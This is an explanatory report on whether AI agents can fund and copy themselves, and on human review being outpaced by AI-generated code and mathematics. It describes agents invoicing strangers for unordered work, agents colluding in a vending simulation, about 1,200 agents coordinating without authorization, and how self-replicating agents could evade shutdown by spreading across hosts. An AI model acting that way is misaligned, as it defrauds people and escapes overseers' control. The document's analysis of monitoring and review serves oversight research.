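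*GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier test in which Bottleneck Labs ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol alone for 24 hours. The agent took in 320.7 million tokens. The test lost $447, including $99.50 the agent spent from its accounts, so the model presumably cost about $350 to run.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can be much cheaper. Qu and colleagues cite a claim by the Chinese company MiniMax that its M2.5 model can run for about $1 an hour in some configurations. An agent could also rent a chip. If the chip from the earlier example, running a model of 50 billion parameters, rents for $4 an hour, a single agent would have to pay the full $4, while 100 agents could split the rent and each write 53 tokens a second.

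| How the agent runs | Cost per agent per day |
|---|---|
| Nonstop output at $20 per million tokens, input not counted | $86 |
| Seven agents tested by Bottleneck Labs, average | At least $133 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, tested by Bottleneck Labs | About $350 |
| MiniMax M2.5 at $1 an hour | $24 |
| Open model, one agent on a rented chip | $96 |
| Open model, 100 agents on a rented chip | $0.96 |

The last figure is optimistic. It requires 100 agents that are busy day and night, with histories short enough to fit together in the chip's memory. The strongest open models are also too large for one chip. But the figure shows that copies can cost far less than the first agent, because once an agent has rented a chip, each additional agent costs almost nothing until the chip is full.

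### Cheaper tokens also help competitors

The cost of a given quality of answer can fall quickly, as with DeepSeek's roughly tenfold saving. Qu and colleagues expect agents to be able to profit from more kinds of work as costs fall.

How much this helps an agent depends on what happens to its fees. Suppose an agent charges $40 for a job that takes a million output tokens.

| | Token cost | Fee | Surplus | Jobs needed to fund a $300 copy |
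|---|---|---|---|---|
| At $20 per million tokens | $20 | $40 | $20 | 15 |
| Tokens ten times cheaper, same fee | $2 | $40 | $38 | 8 |
| Tokens and fee both ten times cheaper | $2 | $4 | $2 | 150 |

The fee is likely to fall, because every other seller can also buy tokens at the lower price, and the customer could give the job directly to a model for $2. If the cost of a copy fell to $30 as well, the agent would again need 15 jobs.

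An agent's copies also compete with it for customers. If customers spend $10,000 a day on a kind of work and each agent needs $96 a day to cover its costs, growth stops at 104 agents. If all costs fell to a tenth and customers still spent $10,000, there would be room for about 1,040. If fees also fell to a tenth and customers bought no more work than before, they would spend only $1,000, and the limit would be 104 again. Customers would probably buy more work at the lower price, so the limit would be between 104 and 1,040. As long as chips are in short supply, a growing population of agents would also have to outbid other customers for computing power.

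### Shops run by AI agents

The best-known test of whether an agent can earn money is Anthropic's *Project Vend*. In 2025 the company and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It lost money, and employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value, according to The Decoder. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the agent customer-management software and added machines in New York and London. The business then rarely had a losing week. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he doubted humans could do much better, though his company builds these systems.

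People contributed a good deal to that result. Anthropic's staff kept changing the software during the test. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), agents choose the products, prices and suppliers for its seven machines, but the company's staff can help with ordering and restock the machines for a fee. The machines are in the offices of AI companies and related firms, where employees may buy from an AI partly out of curiosity. Less friendly customers can ruin such a business. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated a similar machine into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt.

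Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation, also run by Andon Labs, in which an agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year and is scored on the money it has at the end. In a version with three competing machines, Claude Opus 5 finished first with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is about $31 a day, including whatever money it started with. It would cover an agent that costs $1 an hour ($24 a day) to run, but not one that costs $86 a day.

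A full-sized shop has been harder to run profitably. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to run it. *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, on the Ukrainian site bzh.life, relays Bloomberg's report that the shop soon lost about $13,000 and that Luna estimated the break-even point at about $500 a day. Half of that would cover the rent of $7,500 a month. Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU in *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that this was unlikely. The shop was still losing money when an SFGate reporter visited in September.

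The agent, Luna, chooses the stock, sets the prices and interviews applicants, but Andon Labs signed the lease, obtained the permits and legally employs the staff. If Andon Labs withdrew, Luna would have no premises or workers, regardless of its sales.

### Agents told to make money

An agent that works online doesn't have to pay rent or stock shelves. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* imagines a coding agent that starts with $50 and earns $40 for building a web page. At a running cost of $86 a day, the agent would need more than two such jobs every day to cover that cost.

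The agent would also have to do the work well enough to be paid. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test on real freelance projects, in which an agent called Manus succeeded at 2.5% of them. At one success in 40 attempts, a $40 fee averages $1 per attempt, which buys 50,000 output tokens at $20 per million. A simple web page is easier than the animation and architecture projects in that test, and newer agents may do better, so the margin could be much wider.

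Bottleneck Labs gave each of its seven agents $300, a computer, an email address and accounts for banking and taking payments, and told them to make as much money as they could. The agents sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors. Their only revenue was $5 that one agent paid itself. Two agents invoiced strangers for a total of $12,431, mostly for work nobody had ordered. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices and stopped both agents.

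Three days is a short time to start a business, and many people with $300 would also have earned nothing. Seven agents are also a small sample. If each agent had a 10% chance of making a sale in that time, all seven would fail about 48% of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Some of the strangers might also have paid if Bottleneck Labs had let the invoices stand.

The test with GPT-5.6 Sol began with an existing iPhone app, so the agent didn't have to invent a product. The app gained five users and no new revenue. Websites' bot detection kept the agent from advertising the app, and its bank cards didn't work, partly because of a fault in the bank's software. The agent spent its $99.50 on a service that supplies testers and set up the campaign to reward them for buying the app.

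A smaller project began in September 2026 with $100 and a target of $10,000 in 60 days. A person set up the accounts and a prepaid card, and the project had no revenue after two days, according to the agent's own log in Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*. According to the same log, another AI-run business reported no revenue after about 200 days.

The clearest example of income comes from blogging. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post whose author says his agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about 10 cents a post, or $29 a day, enough to run a cheap model but not an expensive one. This is one person's claim about one week, and the income depends on a platform that pays for such posts.

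### Agents marketed as self-funding

In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen announced Automaton, which he described as the first AI to earn its own existence and replicate without a human. Bankless explains that the agent pays for its computing from a cryptocurrency wallet, cuts its spending when the balance is low and stops running when the balance reaches zero. It can use part of any profit to fund a copy of itself.

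The first Automaton's wallet held 42.17 USDC, a digital coin worth about one dollar, according to Blockworks' *Thursday links*. That would pay for about 12 hours at $86 a day, or 42 hours at $1 an hour. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) relays Wen's claims that thousands of agents were already running and that they used up $1,000 in server credits within minutes. Nobody has verified these claims, and the second doesn't show that the agents earned anything. In August, Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* again described how a profitable agent could fund a copy, but gave no example of an agent that had done so.

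Automaton's design would make a good test if Wen published how many agents people had started, how many were still running months later and how much money owners had added to the agents' wallets. A count of active agents alone wouldn't be enough, because owners might be paying to keep them running, as on Moltbook.

Some agents hold large sums. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, became a "crypto millionaire" according to a BBC headline that Qu and colleagues cite. A million dollars would run an agent that costs $86 a day for about 32 years. But Qu and colleagues note that most such agents depend on a single source of income, usually meme coins, which are digital coins bought as a joke or a gamble. Spore.fun, a 2024 project in which agents reproduce and compete, also depends on a single source. A windfall from speculators can keep an agent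 running for years, but it doesn't give each new copy its own income.

### Tests of copying

An agent with enough money would still have to complete every step of copying itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 simplified tasks, such as buying computing power or passing an identity check. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

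The institute still judged that models were "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at setting up a copy on a new machine and keeping it running. A real attempt would succeed only if all the steps worked in sequence without anyone noticing. If an agent had one attempt at each of four steps, and each step independently had a 60% chance of success, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13).

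Identity checks were a particular obstacle. In tests from earlier in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found that models handled cryptocurrency well but failed completely at the checks banks use to verify their customers. It concluded that they would struggle to use ordinary financial services without human help. In Bottleneck Labs' tests, people provided that help by opening the agents' accounts. Qu and colleagues point out that some sellers of AI models and servers accept cryptocurrency, so an agent could buy what it needs without a bank. It would still have trouble selling to the many customers who pay by card.

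These results are more than a year old. In the experiments in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), publicly available models completed an entire copying process, including a chain of copies in different parts of the world. That weakens the institute's finding about the later steps. But according to the paper, an agent acting on its own initiative would face more barriers than one a person had deliberately released. Copying also doesn't earn an agent the money to run its copies.

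### METR's threat model and its critics

METR is concerned that agents could earn money, obtain computing power and make copies outside anyone's control until people could no longer shut them down. The 2023 definition doesn't require an agent to steal its own model from the developer, because someone else might already have leaked or stolen it. Open-weight models can be copied without theft. The definition counts copies because even simple kinds of harm become serious when a large population of agents carries them out. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which cites METR's 2024 work, adds that developers could no longer stop such agents by monitoring requests or switching off servers.

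One objection is that agents can't earn enough to pay for their own running. Qu and colleagues accept this for the near term, but reply that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow field, or only some of the time. That is a good reply about whether one agent can survive, but it works less well for growth, because copies quickly fill a narrow field and then take customers from one another.

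Crime is a more plausible way for an agent to cover its costs. Michael Smith's fake streams earned about $3,300 a day, which would cover the running costs of 38 agents at $86 a day each. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximize revenue may find illegal work more profitable. But fraud gives victims, banks and platforms a reason to shut the agent down, which shortens the time it can run and raises the amount it has to earn each day.

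Another objection is that cloud companies and governments would step in. Qu and colleagues answer that agents can spread across providers and countries, so central control affects how common they are but can't rule them out. How much they add to total AI output, however, depends on how common they are. A few dozen agents that nobody can switch off could do real damage, but at 4.3 million tokens a day each, they would add almost nothing to the quadrillions of tokens that Google's models process every month.

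It is also unclear how capable the models would have to be. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a METR estimate that autonomous replication requires the ability to complete tasks that take people weeks. GPT-5, released in August 2025, completed half of software tasks that take a person about two hours and 17 minutes. That task length would have to double about five times to reach two working weeks, or 80 hours. Newer models have narrowed the gap, so the objection that models aren't capable enough is weaker than it was in 2025.

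None of these calculations applies to agents that use computing power without paying for it. According to METR, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files without authorization in July 2026, but they used OpenAI's own computing power.

How easily people could stop a self-funding agent depends on where its model runs. If the agent buys tokens from a company such as OpenAI, the company can close the agent's account, which disables every copy using that account. If the agent runs an open model on a rented server, the server's owner can shut down that copy, but copies on other servers keep running. Stopping them all would require each host to recognize the agent among its paying customers.

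## Code and proofs produced faster than people can check them

An owner who can switch an agent off may still not know whether its work is good, because someone has to check it and people read slowly.

Google's count of about 13,000 tokens a day for every person on Earth comes to roughly 10,000 words each, or 40 minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. Reading all of it would take about 670 million people working eight hours every day. Most of these tokens are input, but reading only what Google's models write would still take about 42 million people, based on the upper estimate of that output.

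People cannot read everything AI systems produce, so overseeing it means checking a selection or using software to check the rest. Code and mathematics are good areas for judging how well this works, because programmers and mathematicians were reviewing one another's work long before AI.

### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared version.

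*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives the following numbers for every 100 pull requests in early 2025.

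| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The company kept up by letting changes skip human review, and towards the end it began to approve some automatically. People also approved about half of all pull requests without commenting, and the records can't show whether they read the code.

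The usual signs of trouble barely changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues call this essentially flat, but the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository (the store of a project's code) in the two weeks after their AI-written change was merged.

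This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower damage. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a fault, and fewer people were looking for one. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, and code that is hard to maintain may never lead to a revert. The company may also have applied its AI label mostly to safer changes.

The study can't establish AI's exact effect on output, because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them. Comparing developers with their coworkers in the same month gives a 1.46-fold gain, which He and colleagues treat as their main estimate. They regard the company's results as an upper bound for the industry because it paid for unlimited use of the tools. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure what the code is worth, and it understates the reviewers' extra work because the median pull request grew from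 35 lines to 61.

### From written code to software in use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched users of AI tools with similar developers and compared their commits (saved sets of changes). Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

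Much less of this work reached users. MIT Sloan, Demirer's business school, reports that the same developers started 50% more projects and issued 30% more releases. Quartz (2026) reports a wider gap in the study, with 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases.

Demirer and his coauthors explain the gap by human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula, if both kinds of effort start at 1 and count equally,

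output = ((*A*⁻³ + *H*⁻³) ÷ 2)^(−1/3),

where *A* is AI effort and *H* is human effort. Raising *A* to 2.8 while *H* stays at 1 increases output by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would increase it by no more than 26%. If human effort doubled as well, output would rise by 127%. The equal weights are an assumption, so the result's closeness to the measured 30% may be partly luck, but the formula shows how a fixed amount of human work can hold back a process that is otherwise automated.

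People have to decide what to build as well as review it, and either task could be the bottleneck. Users' attention is also scarce. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Nobody outside the company has checked this figure, and it doesn't measure how much code Anthropic produces or how much of it people review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote a similar share of the code, yet output per developer had only doubled.

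### Review and its limits in open-source projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. By the end of the study, 17% of their pull requests showed traces of AI authorship. About 80% of pull requests without such traces were formally reviewed by a person other than the author, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for those with traces was typically about eight percentage points lower.

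Weighting the results by contributor eliminated that gap, so a few very active contributors probably caused it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", a term that suggests people running many agents at once, the rate dropped below 30%, from about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source projects closed most AI-assisted pull requests without explicit review. About two thirds of these came from people who didn't own the code they were changing, and such contributors got approval faster than core members did.

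When people do review AI-written code, it seems to take them longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human code. He and colleagues found no extra rounds at their company, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to merge.

According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), open-source projects have responded with rules that mostly still permit AI assistance but require contributors to disclose it, stay involved and answer for the result. These rules are associated with more disclosure and longer review discussions, so they may improve each review without reducing the number of reviews needed.

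Suppose volunteers can review 80 changes a week and receive 100. The backlog grows by 20 a week and reaches 1,040 after a year, or 13 weeks of work. A disclosure rule shortens the queue only if it deters some contributors. A cap of 80 submissions a week would stop the queue from growing, but the project would turn away good changes along with bad ones unless it could tell them apart in advance.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

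On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. If an expert needed two weeks to check each manuscript, checking them all would take about 29 years of full-time work. Few people could check any given manuscript, because each concerns a specialized problem.

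People started this work. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model received roughly 4,000 problems in an internal evaluation and that OpenAI published the results it considered significant. Some mathematicians suspect that the model also came up with problems, because they doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of such specific questions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer a question about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, OpenAI paid for the computing and chose what to release.

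Many of the manuscripts come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. By late November, about 42% of the main results had one, according to OpenAI's repository. For the rest, readers have to rely on the written argument.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. The company also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, claims and assumptions. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts.

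Mathematicians have only begun to check the rest. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him and one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects errors, some possibly serious, among those without a Lean proof. Infobae's account from late November, almost eight weeks after the release, does not include a count of manuscripts that mathematicians had confirmed.

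Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve, because they matter for judging the results that have no Lean proof. Suppose the model correctly solved 350 of 4,000 problems and wrote a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of the others. About 37 of its 387 results would then be wrong, or almost one in ten. If the rate were 0.1% instead, about one in 100 would be wrong.

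OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August, was much easier to check. In it, OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs and accepted responsibility for their correctness. OpenAI could have limited the October release in the same way. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, said the company should have started with the manuscripts that Lean had checked.

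The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine mathematicians whom OpenAI consulted about the release, cannot impose a limit. AGMAI states that its members take no payment and that each company is responsible for its own decisions. The group has recommended that AI companies supply Lean proofs, explain how they selected problems and fund experts to analyse the results, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

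### What a Lean check leaves to people

When Lean accepts a proof, the stated theorem follows from the definitions and rules in the code. People still have to check that the definitions and theorem match the paper's claims, but they can do this without reading the whole proof, which may save a great deal of work.

Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and 17 more to formalize and verify it. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean code did not correspond to the proof in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If so, the Lean check supports a different argument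 from the one in the paper.

A later result from OpenAI concerned Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Five physicists confirmed that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem, but they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post on Columbia University's mathematics department website, objects that the theorem establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official problem statement explicitly excludes. Lean can't settle that dispute, because both sides can accept the proof and still disagree about whether it answers the question.

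Lean also can't check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems, but GPT-5 had only found existing papers that solved them, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Scientific American reports that mathematicians traced the key step in a more recent proof by OpenAI's Astra model to ideas in papers from 2016 and 2019.

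A valid proof also doesn't guarantee that anyone understands why the theorem is true. The 722 manuscripts include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate solutions to many optimization problems are hard to find. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) noted in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had understood it or almost any of the others. Mathematicians can safely use such a theorem, but they may not learn a method from its proof that would help with the next problem.

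Some results have no Lean proof because translating them is a large task. Epoch AI describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that became 1.2 million lines of Lean code, mainly because it relied on a deep earlier result that nobody had formalized. Translation should get easier as more of mathematics becomes available in Lean, since later proofs can reuse the code.

### Checking a random sample

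Most AI output has no equivalent of Lean, but people can estimate how often it is faulty by checking a random sample. If a fraction *p* of all items is faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen items contain no fault is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if 300 random items show no fault, the fault rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If one of the 300 is faulty, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

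Reviewers can keep measuring the fault rate without hiring more people as output grows, because a sample of 300 gives as precise an estimate for a billion items as for 100,000.

The number of faults still depends on volume. At a fault rate of 1%, a system that produces 10,000 items a day makes 100 faulty ones, and a system that produces a million makes 10,000. To be sure that daily faults stay below a fixed limit, a checker has to examine a larger sample as output rises. For a limit of 100 faults a day, a sample of 300 with no faults is enough at 10,000 items a day, but a million items a day requires a fault-free sample of 30,000.

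Sampling is a poor way to rule out rare, severe faults. To show that fewer than one item in a million is faulty, reviewers would have to check 3 million items without finding a fault. At ten minutes each, that would take 500,000 hours, or 250 people working full time for a year. The company studied by He and colleagues produced fewer than 200,000 pull requests in 28 months, so even checking all of them would not have been enough.

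The formula also assumes that reviewers recognize every fault they see. If they catch only half, they need twice as many checks for the same assurance. The sample must also be random. If developers know which changes reviewers will examine, they may take more care over those, and the sample will have fewer faults than the rest.

A company can review all of the most dangerous code changes and only a sample of the rest. If 1% of a million changes affect payments or logins, people could check those 10,000 and a small sample of the others. This works only if the company can tell beforehand which changes are dangerous, and a fault in a change that looks harmless could still get through.

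Sampling is less useful for mathematics. Finding no errors in a sample of 60 manuscripts would show that fewer than about 5% of all the manuscripts were wrong, but a mathematician who wants to build on one theorem needs to know whether that theorem is right. Errors can also spread from one result to others, as OpenAI's sign error did.

### False alarms

Catching rare dangerous actions requires checking every action, so a company may use monitoring software to do this and pass the suspicious ones to people. Suppose an AI system takes a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor that catches all ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless actions produces about 1,010 alerts a day, and only about 1% of those alerts are for harmful actions.

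At ten minutes per alert, 21 people would need a full working day to review them all. With 99 false alarms for each real one, they might also start dismissing alerts too quickly. If the system grew to ten million actions a day, the company would need about 210 people. Even an accurate monitor that cuts the demand for human review a thousandfold therefore leaves that demand growing with output.

The company could make the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor would miss more harmful actions. The company could also add a second monitor to check the alerts from the first. If the second wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless actions it checked, independently of the first, only about ten false alarms a day would reach people. If it also caught nine out of ten harmful actions, people would see about nine real alerts a day too, but one harmful action a day would get through.

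### AI systems as reviewers

The strongest reason to let AI review AI output is that review capacity can then grow with the output. Operators can run more copies of a reviewing model within minutes, whereas training a programmer or mathematician takes years. An AI reviewer can also examine every change, including the many that no person would look at.

Reviewing a proof or program can be easier than writing it, because a reviewer can show that it is wrong by finding one false step or one failed test. Even an untrusted AI reviewer can be useful in such cases, since a person or an ordinary program can confirm the fault it reports.

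A report that finds no fault is harder to confirm than one that finds a fault. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of faults would together miss only 4% if their mistakes were unrelated, but still 20% if they overlooked the same faults. AI reviewers may well share blind spots with the models they check, since developers train models on similar data and on other models' output.

AI reviews also raise doubts that only people can resolve. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the 722 manuscripts. Its answer described at least one of the high-profile results as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a complete expert audit, according to ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Only that audit can determine whether the warning is correct.

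According to the summary of a study on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and research, code reviews by AI agents speed up decisions but don't consistently improve the quality of review. At He and colleagues' company, review bots wrote about half of all comments on pull requests, adding to the text that developers had to deal with. An agent might answer such a comment with new code, which another agent then reviews. These exchanges raise the reproduction number of the output, although a person can end them by closing the pull request.

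Besides finding faults, human review teaches programmers how a system works, because they read their colleagues' changes. They don't learn this when an AI does the review. After some years, a company that relies on AI review might have few people left who can judge whether the AI is right. A person also has to answer for code that causes harm, so open-source projects hold human contributors accountable for work they did with AI.

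A company can estimate how reliable an AI reviewer is by planting known faults in code and counting how many it finds. If the reviewer finds all of 300 planted faults, the same sampling formula puts its miss rate for such faults below about 1% with 95% confidence. But people can plant only the kinds of faults they have thought of, so the test gives little assurance that the reviewer will catch a new model's mistakes if nobody has seen that kind before.
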